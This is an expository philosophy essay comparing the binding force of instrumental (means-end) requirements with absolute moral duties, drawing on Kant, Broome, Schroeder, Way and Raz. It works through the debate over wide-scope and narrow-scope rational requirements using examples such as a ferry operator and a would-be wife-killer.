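# Binding force of instrumental requirements compared with absolute moral duties

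## What are instrumental requirements and absolute duties, and what makes either binding?

An instrumental requirement is a requirement to take the means to an end. For example, someone who wants to catch the 7:40 train has to leave the house by 7:20. Most people think moral duties, such as the duty not to poison a neighbour, apply regardless of what a person wants. Some philosophers have also held that certain moral duties are absolute, meaning that no cost to the person herself and no benefit to anyone else could justify a breach. The requirement to leave by 7:20 seems much weaker than an absolute duty, but it still has some force. Someone who is set on catching the train, knows when she has to leave and stays in her chair has made a mistake, though it is surprisingly hard to say what the mistake is. How the two kinds of requirement compare is an old question in moral philosophy, and much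 of the modern debate starts from a few pages of Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785).

### Kant's three kinds of imperative

For Kant, an imperative is a principle expressed with an "ought". It applies only to a will that might fail to follow it, because a perfectly good will would act well of its own accord. Hypothetical imperatives, his name for instrumental requirements, present an action as necessary for something else that the person wills or might will. Categorical imperatives present an action as necessary in itself, without reference to a further end. A categorical duty is one that applies to people in this way, whatever their aims.

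Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into two kinds. Rules of skill concern the means to ends that a person may or may not have, whether or not those ends are good. He holds that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth as rules of skill, since both achieve their purpose perfectly. Counsels of prudence concern the means to happiness, an end that he thinks every human being has by natural necessity. The commands of morality differ from both because they do not depend on any such end.

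Kant argues that the same principle underlies both skill and prudence. Whoever wills an end also wills the means that are indispensable to it and within her power, so far as reason has a decisive influence on what she does. For example, geometry shows that to bisect a line accurately, one has to draw two arcs from its endpoints. If someone knows this and fully wills the bisected line, willing the arcs is part of willing that end. Kant calls this connection analytic because it follows from the concept of willing an end.

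The provisos matter. If there were a second way to bisect the line, she could skip the arcs without fault, provided she used the other method. The proviso about reason matters even more. Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, observes that the folklore version of the principle leaves it out, and that without it nobody could will an end and fail to will the means. It would then make no sense to say that anyone *ought* to will the means.

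Kant concludes that principles of prudence, strictly speaking, cannot be commands at all. Everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say for certain what would make her so. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. Principles of prudence can therefore only be advice about what works well on average, such as diet, frugality and politeness.

Kant denies that hypothetical imperatives are laws because what someone must do only for a discretionary aim is not necessary in itself, since "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim". We cannot escape an unconditional command this way. But the argument covers only aims we can give up. On Kant's own account nobody can stop wanting to be happy, so the argument applies to a geometer's aims but not to the pursuit of happiness. To deny that the requirements of prudence are laws, he needs his other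 objection, that the means to happiness are uncertain. If an instrumental requirement rested on an end we could not give up and called for means we knew for certain, it would still be hypothetical by his definition, but the argument about giving up the aim would not apply to it.

In the same pages, Kant writes that the three kinds of principle differ in how they necessitate the will, and his word for the difference, *Ungleichheit*, can also mean inequality. Allen Wood, who translated the text, suggests that Kant may be ranking them, so that morality overrides prudence in a conflict and prudence overrides skill. This ranking doesn't follow from the claim that people can escape some requirements and not others, because a requirement that someone can escape might still outweigh a great deal while it applies to her.

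### What "absolute" can mean

Philosophers use "absolute" in several senses. Sometimes they mean only that a duty applies whatever a person's aims are. Kant uses the word this way when he writes that prudence commands an action not absolutely but only as a means. Many small duties are absolute in this sense, such as the duty to keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch even if you would rather stay at home.

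"Absolute" can also mean that a duty has no exceptions. An exception is a case the duty doesn't cover, such as self-defence in "Do not kill, except in self-defence". Kant's notion of a perfect duty comes close to this sense, but it rules out only exceptions in favour of inclination. A rule can have no exceptions without being categorical. For example, the chess rule that bishops move diagonally has none, but it applies only to people playing chess.

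A duty can apply in a case and still be outweighed. Someone who misses lunch with a friend because she stopped to pull a stranger out of a canal did have a duty to be at the restaurant, and she owes her friend an explanation, but she was right to stop. An absolute duty, in the most demanding sense, is a categorical duty that no competing consideration can outweigh. This is the sense that makes the comparison with instrumental requirements interesting. Such a duty might contain an exception. "Do not kill, except in self-defence" would be absolute if nothing could outweigh it in the cases it covers.

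Two absolute duties can never conflict, since each would have to outweigh the other. That is probably one reason why the usual candidates are prohibitions. A person can refrain from murder and torture at the same time, but two absolute duties of rescue would conflict if two people were drowning at opposite ends of a lake and she could reach only one. Prohibitions can still be very demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the case of someone who can save her own life only by intentionally killing an innocent person. If the duty not to kill holds there, she has to accept her own death, and some philosophers think that even this duty is sometimes too demanding.

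### Conditions that are not aims

Instrumental requirements and absolute duties can both be stated with "if", so the word doesn't distinguish them. "If you want to bisect the line, draw the arcs" and "if you promise, keep it" have the same grammar, but they differ in whether they still bind someone whose desires change. A geometer who no longer wants to bisect the line doesn't have to draw the arcs, while someone who promised to come to lunch still has to go after losing interest.

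In *How to be a deontic buck-passer*, Metz (2019) gives an example in which A promises B that they will meet at noon, but when the time comes A would prefer to watch television. A must keep the promise because A made it. The promise is a triggering condition, an act or event that brings a duty into force without making the duty depend on anyone's aims. Promising is a useful case because A was free not to promise, which shows that control over whether a duty begins differs from control over whether it lasts.

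Some duties are triggered by events that the person did not choose. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a pond and can save the child, though her clothes will get dirty. She did nothing to bring the duty on herself beyond being there.

A requirement can also be instrumental even if its wording contains no "if". "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" looks unconditional, but Kant worries that it may only be prudential advice not to lie because you would lose your credit if the lie came out. He thinks no example could settle the matter, since nobody can show by experience that a hidden fear of disgrace played no part in an honest act.

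### Five features of binding force

The "binding force" of a requirement is easier to treat as a general name for five features that can vary separately. Philosophers often write about it as if it were one quantity, though Philippa Foot doubted that the phrase had a clear sense.

A requirement's *reach* is the set of people it applies to. On Schroeder's narrow-scope reading of Kant, a hypothetical imperative applies only to people who have the end, and its "ought" governs only the means. Many interpreters disagree and give the "ought" wide scope, so that it governs the whole conditional and everyone must either take the means or give up the end. Schroeder notes, though, that prudence applies to everyone and still isn't categorical. For Kant, happiness consists in the fulfilment of one's ends, so anyone who wills any ends at all has to look after their own happiness. Universal reach is therefore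 not enough to make a duty categorical. It also matters why the requirement applies to everyone, and prudence does so because of people's aims.

*Release* concerns whether and how someone can get free of a requirement without breaking it, and who has the power to free her. The geometer can free herself by dropping the project. With a promise, the other party usually has that power, so the friend can call off lunch.

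A requirement is *strict* if every case of non-compliance is a failure, and not strict if a better reason can justify some of them. Whether a requirement is strict is a separate question from what someone has most reason to do. In another of Metz's examples, A is choosing between the cinema, the theatre and a book at home, and has slightly more reason to go to the theatre because she hasn't been for months. One would advise the theatre, but she does nothing wrong by staying in, and it seems odd to say that she *has* to go. Metz explains this by saying that a requirement rules out alternatives. A promise to meet for lunch both favours going and counts decisively against watching television instead, while the long absence from the theatre only favours going to the theatre.

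*Weight* covers what a requirement outweighs and how much a person must sacrifice to meet it. Some authors use the "stringency" of a duty to mean its weight and others use it to mean strictness, which has caused some confusion. The two are different. A library's due date is strict, since a book returned even one day after it is late, but it has very little weight.

Finally, a requirement has *authority* if there is a real reason to comply with it, and not merely a rule that one breaks by not complying. Philosophers disagree deeply about what could supply such a reason. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe several positions. Expressivists hold that judgements about what one ought to do express desires, plans and similar attitudes rather than report facts. Realists think that facts about what people have reason to do exist prior to anyone's deliberation, and that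 deliberation must conform to them. Kantian constructivists hold that practical principles get their authority from the will itself, because accepting these principles is part of what it is to be a rational agent.

If the constructivists are right, hypothetical and categorical imperatives have the same source, and nobody can assume in advance that one has more authority than the other. Realism leaves the question open, because there may or may not be a fact that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it.

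### Two ways to measure weight

We can measure a requirement's weight by effort, meaning how much burden a person must accept to comply, or by precedence, meaning what the requirement may displace when she can't do everything. It would be natural to expect a weighty duty to rank high on both measures.

Frances Kamm's *Supererogation and Obligation* (1985) gives the case that contradicts this expectation, and Muñoz's *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* sets out its structure. Someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way she finds that she could save a stranger's life, but only by giving up a kidney. She may do nothing rather than give up the kidney, because that sacrifice is supererogatory (good but beyond the call of duty). She may also give up the kidney and miss the lunch. But she may not miss the lunch in order to do nothing.

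These three judgements do not fit on one scale. If they did, doing nothing would rank at least as high as the rescue, and the rescue at least as high as the lunch, so doing nothing would rank at least as high as the lunch. It doesn't, since she has to go to the lunch. Muñoz cites Kamm's 1996 answer that there are two independent dimensions. The rescue may take precedence over more things than the promise does, while the promise demands greater efforts.

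One duty could take precedence over another yet require less sacrifice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the rescue matters 50 and the promise 20, so the rescue takes precedence. Suppose also that a person may count her own losses ten times over when the duty is to help strangers, but only once when it is to keep a promise. The multiplier comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. She must then accept a loss of up to 5 for the rescue (50 ÷ 10) and up to 20 for the promise.

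Treating the two duties differently has some independent support. Muñoz quotes Hurka and Shubert, who argue that the permission to favour oneself must weigh less against prohibitions such as the one on killing than against the duty to do good. Extending this argument to promises is a further but fairly natural step. Much then depends on the multiplier. Someone who agrees with Singer that duties of aid are very demanding will set it well below ten. At 2.5 the two limits are equal, and below that the tests give the same ranking. The claim that the tests disagree therefore depends on the ordinary view that morality lets people keep their kidneys.

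Muñoz objects to Kamm's answer even on the ordinary view. If a person could also save two strangers by giving up the same kidney, it would be wrong to save only one. But if the single rescue is easier to justify than the lunch, whatever rules out the single rescue should also rule out the lunch, and the chance to save two strangers doesn't oblige anyone to skip lunch and lose a kidney. Muñoz instead measures a sacrifice by how much worse off a person would be than under the particular alternative she is considering. She keeps her kidney whether she keeps the promise or does nothing, so she can't cite it as an excuse for staying at home. Nor can she cite it as an excuse for saving only one stranger, since she would lose the same kidney by saving two.

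This seems right, and it amends the effort test without abolishing it. Anyone who asks how much sacrifice a duty can require must also ask "compared with what?". Philosophers still discuss how the two measures are related. Kamm and Heyd (2023), in *Supererogation and Duty*, consider whether acts beyond duty may take precedence over negative duties as well as positive ones, and how this relates to the personal sacrifices those duties require.

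The tests must give the same result for an absolute duty. Nothing may take precedence over the duty, including the person's own loss, so no loss to her can excuse a breach.

### One ferry, three requirements

A ferry operator has to keep her lifeboats in working order. The work is the same whether she has to do it because she wants her insurer's discount, because her passengers could drown, or because a statute requires it.

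| | She wants the discount | Passengers could drown | A statute requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Operators who want the discount | Anyone who carries passengers | Anyone the statute covers |
| Release | She can drop the aim | She can stop carrying passengers | The regulator can exempt her |
| Strictness | No justified lapse while she keeps the aim | A good enough reason can justify a lapse | Depends on the wording |
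| Weight | What the discount is worth | Heavy on both tests | The penalty, plus any moral weight the law has |
| Authority | Disputed | Hard to doubt | The breach is certain, the reason less so |

Closing the ferry line would free her from the duty to her passengers by removing the condition that triggers it, since nobody would then be in danger on her boat. This differs from the exit she has from the discount. If she merely stopped caring about her passengers but kept carrying them, she would still have the duty.

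Surprisingly, the order reverses for strictness, and the instrumental requirement is stricter than the moral duty. Suppose that a wildfire reaches an island village and the only ferry has one lifeboat out of service. The operator should probably sail, since the villagers are in more danger from the fire than from the crossing. She has failed to keep the boats in order, but she is fully justified in sailing. It is hard to construct a similar case for the discount. If she still intends to get it and knows that servicing the boats is the only way, no reason for leaving them unserviced, however good, will make her intentions consistent with what she does. An excellent reason to skip the work would be a reason to give up on the discount.

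The absolute duty has more weight than the instrumental requirement in this example. Suppose a boat operator has to service her boats to get a discount, and the upkeep costs $2,500 a year while the discount saves her $6,000. If dearer parts raised the upkeep to $7,000, she should give up the discount, but the same $7,000 would not excuse taking passengers to sea without usable lifeboats. The difference comes from how little is at stake in the discount. If her whole business and forty jobs depended on it, servicing the boats would matter much more, even though it would still be a means to an end she had chosen.

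The statute combines features of both. It might cover only vessels with more than twelve seats, so an operator whose boat has eleven would be exempt regardless of the boat's condition. An operator it does cover can't free herself from it by wanting something else. If an inspector finds a seized winch on her boat, she has broken the rule, whether or not she had a reason to obey it beyond the fine and the danger.

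Servicing a lifeboat is a means both to keeping passengers alive and to getting a discount. The first case seems much more serious, and this can't be explained by the fact that the requirement concerns means, since that is true of both. The difference must have something to do with the end, and with whether the operator is free to drop it. To compare the binding force of instrumental requirements and duties more exactly, we can ask on which of the five features instrumental requirements must fall short, and on which they only tend to fall short because most aims that people choose for themselves are optional and fairly small.

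## Can a conditional requirement be as strict as an unconditional one?

The ferry operator had to service her lifeboats to get the discount, and this requirement was stricter than her duty to her passengers, even though it applied only while she wanted the discount. In *Normative requirements*, the philosopher John Broome (1999) distinguished whether a requirement is conditional from how strict it is, and much of the later debate starts from his distinction. The two are easy to confuse because a conditional requirement leaves people more room than an unconditional one, which can make it seem laxer.

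### Broome's four relations

Let p stand for some fact about you and q for something you might do or intend. O means "you ought to make it true that", and R means "you have a reason to make it true that". The arrow stands for a conditional that is false only when the part before it is true and the part after it is false. Broome's four relations come from choosing O or R and putting it either inside the conditional or in front of it.

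| | Strict | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Detaching: p yields a conclusion about q | p → Oq | p → Rq |
| Not detaching: p yields no conclusion about q alone | O(p → q) | R(p → q) |

In the top row, p is enough to make q something you ought to do or have a reason to do. If a child is drowning in front of you and you could easily pull her out, you ought to pull her out. If a film is good, you have a reason to see it. The formulas in the bottom row have wide scope, so they count only against combining p with not-q. Jonathan Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, cites Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that reasons against hypocrisy have this form. A doctor who smokes has a reason not to combine smoking with telling her patients to quit. But if she can't stop smoking, she should probably still tell them to quit, so this reason is slack.

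A relation is strict if, when p is true and q is false, it follows that you are not entirely as you ought to be. The formula p → Oq is strict because you ought to make q true and you haven't. O(p → q) is just as strict, because you ought to have avoided this combination. Neither of the R formulas is strict, since you may have had a better reason on the other side. Strictness therefore depends on whether the formula contains an "ought" or only a reason. The position of that "ought" or reason affects only detaching.

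In Broome's example, you intend to open some wine and believe that you must fetch the corkscrew to do so. He holds that this intention and belief "normatively require" you to intend to fetch the corkscrew, a relation whose logical part is O(p → q). It doesn't follow that you ought to fetch it, since you may be about to drive home and shouldn't open the wine at all. But if you keep the intention and belief without intending to fetch the corkscrew, you are certainly not as you ought to be. It would follow that you ought to intend to fetch it only if you ought to have the original intention and belief.

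A conditional requirement leaves more room to comply than an unconditional one, but breaching it is just as definite a failure. You breach an unconditional Oq whenever q is false, and you breach O(p → q) only when q is false and p is true. For example, the rule against drinking and driving leaves a person free to drink and take a taxi, or to stay sober and drive, but nobody thinks this makes it lax towards people who drink and drive.

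### The man who intends to hire an assassin

Wide scope is most useful when the end is bad. In *Means-end coherence, stringency, and subjective reasons* (2009), Schroeder describes Zach, who intends to hire an assassin to murder his wife and believes that he can't hire the assassin without paying. It is false that Zach ought to pay, or that he ought to intend to. But if he thinks it over clearly, sticks to his plan and still doesn't intend to pay, something is wrong with him besides the wickedness of the plan.

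If the "ought" has narrow scope, then anyone who intends the end ought to intend the means, so Zach ought to intend to pay. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because Zach would create an obligation just by intending to do something terrible. Shackel (2014), in *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, gives the parallel case of someone who wants to poison his rich aunt and so supposedly ought to give her cyanide.

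A narrow-scope theorist could instead claim only that Zach has some reason to pay. Way objects that this gives up strictness, because people constantly fail to do things they have some reason to do, and there is generally nothing wrong with that. The wide-scope formula avoids both problems. Under it, Zach ought not to have the plan without intending to pay, but he can comply by dropping the plan.

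Ordinary English doesn't settle whether the requirement has narrow or wide scope. "If you want to poison your aunt, you ought to use cyanide" sounds narrow-scope, but *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers* (Worsnip 2015) separates what such sentences mean from what rationality requires. A philosopher can therefore accept the narrow reading of the sentence and still think that the requirement has wide scope.

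Zach's case also shows that a strict requirement can have very little weight. If he never forms the intention to pay, the murder may never happen, so everyone should be glad that he is incoherent. The requirement he breaches is as strict as any, but it has no weight against his wife's life.

Shackel thinks Broome gives up too much to get this result. Broome wants to hold that practical reasoning can require you to go sailing even when it isn't true that you ought to go. But on his account the requirement applies to the relation between your attitudes and sailing, not to sailing itself, which leaves unexplained how reason guides anyone to go sailing. Shackel answers by distinguishing two kinds of normativity. *Correctness* is the kind that the rules of chess have, and *directivity* is the full-blooded kind that ethics deals with. Rationality would then require the poisoner, in the sense of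 correctness, to use cyanide, even though in the directive sense he ought not to.

The objection seems only half right. A requirement on a combination can guide people without specifying one way to comply, as the rule about drinking and driving does. But people who reason about means usually reason forwards, from their end to the step needed to achieve it, and O(p → q) by itself doesn't explain why. Broome later moved somewhat towards Shackel's view. Shackel reports that Broome no longer used "requires" as a normative term in his 2013 book.

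### Schroeder's account of the failing

Schroeder tries to explain what is wrong with Zach without wide scope. One idea is that Zach has a reason to pay, but one so weak that we overlook it. Schroeder had defended such reasons in other cases, and for some time he wondered whether they would help here. He now thinks they can't, because they don't account for the requirement's "stringency", a word that in his paper covers both strictness and weight. Something goes very wrong with Zach, and a very weak reason can't explain that.

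Schroeder's own proposal uses two senses of "ought". In an example from Bernard Williams, a man believes that his glass contains gin and tonic, but it contains petrol. Objectively, he ought not to take a sip, though he subjectively ought to, given what he believes. Schroeder connects the two senses with a test: a person subjectively ought to do something if and only if she has some beliefs that, if true, would make it the case that she objectively ought to do it. The man passes this test for taking a sip.

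Zach doesn't seem to pass the test for paying. His belief that he must pay in order to hire the assassin is probably true, but he objectively ought not to pay. Kieran Setiya argued that this rules out any explanation in terms of a subjective "ought". It also explains why a reason can't be heavy merely from Zach's point of view. If only his belief about payment mattered, and that belief is true, then a heavy subjective reason to pay would mean there really was a heavy reason to pay.

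Schroeder replies that Setiya looked at only one of the relevant beliefs. If Zach also believes that he ought to hire the assassin, the explanation goes like this:

1. Zach intends to hire the assassin.
2. Anyone who intends to do something believes that they ought to do it.
3. If that belief were true, Zach objectively ought to hire her, so by the test he subjectively ought to hire her.
4. Zach believes that he must pay in order to hire her.
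5. If someone subjectively ought to do something and believes that a certain step is necessary for it, she subjectively ought to take that step.
6. So Zach subjectively ought to pay.

Step 5 parallels the principle that if someone objectively ought to do something, they also objectively ought to take the necessary means, a principle that has its own difficulties. Zach's belief that he ought to hire an assassin is false, so it does not follow that he objectively ought to pay.

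So far the derivation covers paying but not intending to pay. To cover intending, Schroeder adds Zach's belief that he won't pay unless he intends to. This belief also separates means from side effects. A bomber who intends to hit a munitions factory may know that he will also hit the school next door, but he doesn't think he needs to intend to hit the school, so the derivation doesn't imply that he ought to intend it. Schroeder also claims an advantage in timing. If there is a standing requirement not to intend an end without intending the means, Zach seems to breach it the moment he decides, before he has had a chance to think about payment. On Schroeder's account, he only has to form the intention before it is time to pay.

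### Does intending involve believing that one ought?

The derivation depends almost entirely on step 2, which is the hardest premise to accept. Suppose Zach is buying milk and decides on the left of two identical cartons, without believing that he ought to take it rather than the right one. If he has to open the left-hand door to reach it but doesn't intend to, he still makes the same sort of mistake as before.

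Schroeder answers that picking the left carton gives Zach a new, very small reason to take it. This reason breaks the tie, so once he has picked, he can believe that he ought to take the left carton. But a reason this small couldn't make it true that anyone ought to hire an assassin. The answer works if settling on something gives a person a reason to do it, which many philosophers deny.

Weakness of will is harder to deal with. Some people intend to do things they firmly believe they ought not to do, yet they still have to take the means. Schroeder doesn't claim to solve this problem, but he suggests several ways to weaken step 2. The weak-willed person may have contradictory beliefs, may believe only that she has adequate reason for what she intends, or may have something like a perceptual impression that she ought to do it without believing it.

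A third case, from Jacob Ross, is a problem for the premise even without weakness of will. Wynn can take one of three envelopes. She knows that the first contains $200, and that one of the other two contains $300 and the other is empty, with each equally likely to hold the money. She sensibly takes the first, since each of the others is worth only $150 on average. But she knows that one of the others holds more, so she intends to take the first while knowing that, objectively, she ought to take a different one.

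For this reason and others, Schroeder restates the account in terms of reasons. Intending an end involves taking oneself to have a reason for it, perhaps a sufficiently weighty one. When someone believes a means is necessary, her subjective reason for the means is at least as weighty as her subjective reason for the end. If she believes it would merely help, her reason for it is weaker, and its weight is proportional to how much she thinks it would help. This account handles optional means better than most rival accounts do. It also explains why passing up a helpful step is less of a mistake than passing up a necessary one.

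But the restated account seems to explain the weight of instrumental requirements without explaining their strictness. Suppose someone intends to go to a concert against her own better judgement. The music gives her a reason of weight 5 to go, and the price gives her a reason of weight 12 not to buy a ticket. Her reason to go gives her an equally weighty reason to buy the ticket, but the price outweighs it, so on balance she subjectively ought not to buy it. If she keeps intending to go and never plans to buy a ticket, then on this account we can criticise her intention but not her failure to plan, and the account was meant to explain what is wrong with that failure.

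Believing that she has adequate reason to go doesn't make the requirement strict. People often have adequate reason for each of two options and do nothing wrong in leaving one of them, so adequate reason for the end gives only adequate reason for the means. The requirement is still strict if she has an impression that she ought to go, which she can have without believing it, just as a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Schroeder thinks this version may have some promise. It is less plausible for Wynn, who has no impression that the first envelope contains the most money.

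### Two objections to wide scope, and Way's defence

Schroeder's case against wide scope starts from moral beliefs rather than intentions. Suppose a wide-scope requirement says that you ought either to do what you believe you ought to do or to give up the belief. Someone who drops a moral belief whenever she isn't going to act on it would comply perfectly, but she would have what Schroeder calls the vice of rationalization. Acting on the belief and dropping it satisfy the requirement equally well, even though dropping a belief because you won't act on it isn't following your conscience.

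The objection is weaker for intentions, and Schroeder grants in a note that his arguments apply more strongly to moral beliefs. Someone who intends to ride a rollercoaster, sees the length of the line and decides not to bother hasn't done anything irrational. Even where one way of complying is worse than the other, a wide-scope theorist can say that some further norm makes it worse.

Schroeder answers that move in the case of moral beliefs. If you ought to do A or B, and you ought not to do B, then you ought to do A. So if a further norm forbids you to change your belief, it follows that you really ought to act on it, and your belief must be true. Patricia Greenspan had made a similar point about ability: if you ought to do A or B, and you *can't* do B, then you ought to do A. This inference is harmless in the case of drinking and driving. Someone who has had three beers can't undo that,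 and it follows, correctly, that she ought not to drive.

The same reasoning is disastrous in Zach's case. Giving up a plan can take time, and until he has done so, he can avoid the forbidden combination only by intending to pay. It seems to follow that, in the meantime, he ought to intend to pay, which is the conclusion wide scope was supposed to block.

Way discusses a permanent version of the problem, in which a smoker is psychologically incapable of giving up her intention to smoke. She needs to buy cigarettes to smoke. If she ought not to intend to smoke without intending to buy cigarettes, and she can't stop intending to smoke, it seems she ought to intend to buy them, even though she may well have no good reason to.

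Way's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of reasons for attitudes. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers you a million dollars to *intend* to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you actually drink it. The money is a benefit of having the intention, so it gives you a "state-given" reason to have it. The sickness would come from drinking the toxin, which is the act you would be intending, so it gives you an "object-given" reason against the intention. Way holds that only object-given reasons bear on whether an attitude is rational.

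A state-given reason for one attitude is also a reason for any other attitude that is a means to it. If having an intention would benefit you, so would having whatever other attitude gets you to have it. Object-given reasons don't carry over in this way. Way's example is Harry, who has good reason to give money to charity but can't bring himself to intend this unless he also intends to tell his colleagues. Harry has an object-given reason to intend to give, but he may have none to intend to tell, because telling his colleagues would only annoy them and the gift doesn't depend on it.

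Way then argues that the smoker's reason to avoid the incoherent combination is object-given. The reason is the fact that buying cigarettes is necessary for smoking, which concerns the two actions and not the benefits of any state of mind. So it doesn't pass to the intention to buy, even though she has no other way to avoid the combination. The reply doesn't affect the drinking case, because that rule concerns actions and Way accepts that reasons for action do pass to the means. Simon Rippon's *In defense of the wide-scope instrumental principle* likewise defends wide-scope reasons that generate no separate reason to take the means.

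I have found no comparable reply to the symmetry objection in Way's paper, and he leaves it for another occasion.

A different difficulty arises if an evil demon will kill you unless you intend some end without intending the necessary means. Surely you ought then to be incoherent if you can. Way accepts that this may be so. He claims that the reason for coherence is conclusive among object-given reasons, and the demon's threat is a state-given one. It would therefore be irrational to hold together the attitudes that would save your life, though you might still be right to do so.

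This limits what Broome's test can establish. If the O in O(p → q) means what you ought to do all things considered, the demon is an exception. If it means what rationality requires, there is no exception, but whether we have any reason to be rational is then an open question. *Is rationality normative?* (Broome, 2007) found no satisfactory argument that we do. An absolute duty would have to be strict in the all-things-considered sense.

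### Complying with a requirement and escaping it

In *Hypothetical Imperatives*, Schroeder (2012) argues that whether the dispute about scope is real depends on how we read "ought". If O(p → q) means only that you won't do everything you ought to do unless p is false or q is true, then narrow-scope theorists accept it too. It would be true even if, as Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny hold, there is no special requirement of coherence and each incoherent person has some particular attitude they ought to lack, or lacks one they ought to have. Zach, for instance, ought not to intend to hire an assassin in the first place.

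On this reading, the formula is too weak to be interesting. Someone who has promised to post a letter won't do everything she ought to do unless she posts it or burns it, but she doesn't fulfil any obligation by burning it. Broome's strictness test uses this weak reading, since it asks only whether someone is entirely as she ought to be. Both sides can therefore agree that means-end requirements are strict but disagree about why.

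Schroeder raises a more substantial question by comparing requirements with laws: does someone who gives up an end comply with an instrumental requirement, or stop being subject to it? In his example, New York traffic law forbids drivers to turn right at a red light. A driver in New York who waits for green complies with the law. A driver in Cairo who turns right on red neither breaks the law nor complies with it, because the New York legislature has no jurisdiction over him. A New Yorker who leaves the state is no longer subject to it. If instrumental requirements have narrow scope, giving up an end is like leaving the state. If they have wide scope, everyone is always subject to them, and giving up the end is one way to comply.

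### What Kant thought

Kant's interpreters disagree about the same question. In an influential 1973 article, Thomas Hill argued that a single Hypothetical Imperative underlies all of Kant's particular hypothetical imperatives and requires every rational agent to take the necessary means to her ends or give up those ends. Schroeder's narrow-scope reading rules out such an imperative.

Schroeder draws some of his evidence from Kant's claim that moral imperatives are uniquely hard to explain because they rest on no presupposition. Hill's single imperative doesn't rest on one either, so it ought to be just as puzzling. Hill replies that morality has other features that set it apart. Jean Hampton accepts that the two are equally puzzling and concludes that Kant was wrong to think hypothetical imperatives easier to explain. Schroeder thinks it more likely that the interpreters have misread Kant.

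Kant also distinguished "assertoric" imperatives, which concern ends people actually have, from "problematic" ones, which concern ends they might have. If the requirement has wide scope, whether someone has the end makes no difference to what she ought to do. Kant later wrote, in an introduction to the *Critique of Judgment* that he left unpublished, that the phrase "problematic imperative" was contradictory. This makes sense if someone without the end is under no imperative at all. Finally, when Kant argues that hypothetical imperatives are analytic, he analyses the concept of willing an end. To establish Hill's imperative this way, he would have had to analyse the concept of an agent.

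Hill's reading is attractive mainly because it avoids bootstrapping. On the narrow reading, a man who wills to be an axe-murderer ought to sharpen his axe. Schroeder answers that Kant needn't accept this, because Kant distinguishes the capacity for choice (*Willkür*) from the will that gives laws (*Wille*), and only the first can adopt bad ends. On this account, nobody can will to be an axe-murderer in the sense that matters for hypothetical imperatives.

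Schroeder's textual evidence is strong, but this answer faces two difficulties. First, Kant himself counted the poisoner's recipe as a rule of skill. Second, if the would-be murderer wills nothing in the relevant sense, we still need to explain what is wrong with him when he settles on his plan and takes no steps towards it. This is Zach's problem again, and Hill's reading offers an answer to it.

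In the later paper Schroeder comes closer to Hill's view. He finds it as hard to see what could have jurisdiction over every rational agent as to see how New York could regulate drivers in Buenos Aires. A person's jurisdiction over herself is less mysterious, and Kant thought that rational agents give themselves laws. On this view, a person who wills an end commits herself to the means she believes necessary, much as a legislature binds drivers by passing a statute. Her authority has limits, just as New York's legislature can't impose a poll tax on voters, and Schroeder suggests that the Categorical Imperative describes those limits. She can repeal her law by giving up the end, but as long as she keeps the end, she breaks that law whenever she fails to intend a means she believes necessary.

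## Does having an aim give anyone a reason to take the means?

Willing an end may be like passing a law, but it isn't obvious that anyone has a reason to obey a silly law. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way asks whether rationality is normative in the way that morality and prudence are, and etiquette and freemasonry aren't. For instrumental requirements, this is the question of authority. The ferry operator aims to get the insurer's discount, and she will be incoherent if she keeps that aim and knowingly leaves her lifeboats unserviced, but does the aim give her any reason to service them?

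Two common thoughts are in tension. One is that means get their value from ends, so Zach's plan to hire an assassin gives him no reason to pay her. The other is that if he has this plan but doesn't intend to pay her, he makes the same sort of mistake as someone who has a good plan but doesn't intend the necessary means. Joseph Raz tried to keep both thoughts and ended up denying that instrumental rationality exists.

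### Raz's argument that instrumental rationality is a myth

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, starts with reasons that don't depend on anyone's aims. In his example, Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. Feeding the child isn't one of her ends, though she will do it if the crying disturbs her. She clearly has a reason to feed the child, and it would be very odd to say she has no reason to buy food. Raz generalises this as the "facilitative principle". If you have a reason to do something and no other reason defeats it, you have a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible, but only one of them. If you have such a reason to be in Oxford, you have a reason to drive or to take the train or the bus, whether or not you intend to go.

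Instrumental reasons, then, come from the worth of what the means would achieve. The ferry operator has a reason to service her lifeboats because the discount of $6,000 a year is worth having. A rival who has never thought about the discount, but would gain as much from it, has the same reason. People can therefore have an instrumental reason without having the aim, even though they wouldn't be incoherent if they didn't take the means.

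Later the same year, in *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) explained why he thinks having an aim adds no reason to take the means. Having an intention is just a fact about someone, as leaning north is a fact about a tree. The tree gives him no reason to go north, and he can't see how intending to go there would, though the intention is much more likely to get him there. A sick person has reason to take medicine because the illness threatens her health, not because curing it is her goal.

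Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car, knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, and says that she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Broome explained this by saying that she ought not to combine intending to buy the car with not intending to make an offer. This was supposed to imply nothing about whether she ought to intend to make an offer.

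Raz argues that if there is a reason to avoid having an aim without taking the means, there is also a reason to take the means, because doing so is one way to avoid that combination. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, illustrates the point with milk. If you *ought* to buy a gallon of milk and the shop has two brands, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A. But if you have *a reason* to buy milk, you do seem to have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, though none to buy both. So although a wide-scope requirement doesn't imply that you ought to take the means, it would still give you a reason to take them, and Zach would have a reason to pay the assassin.

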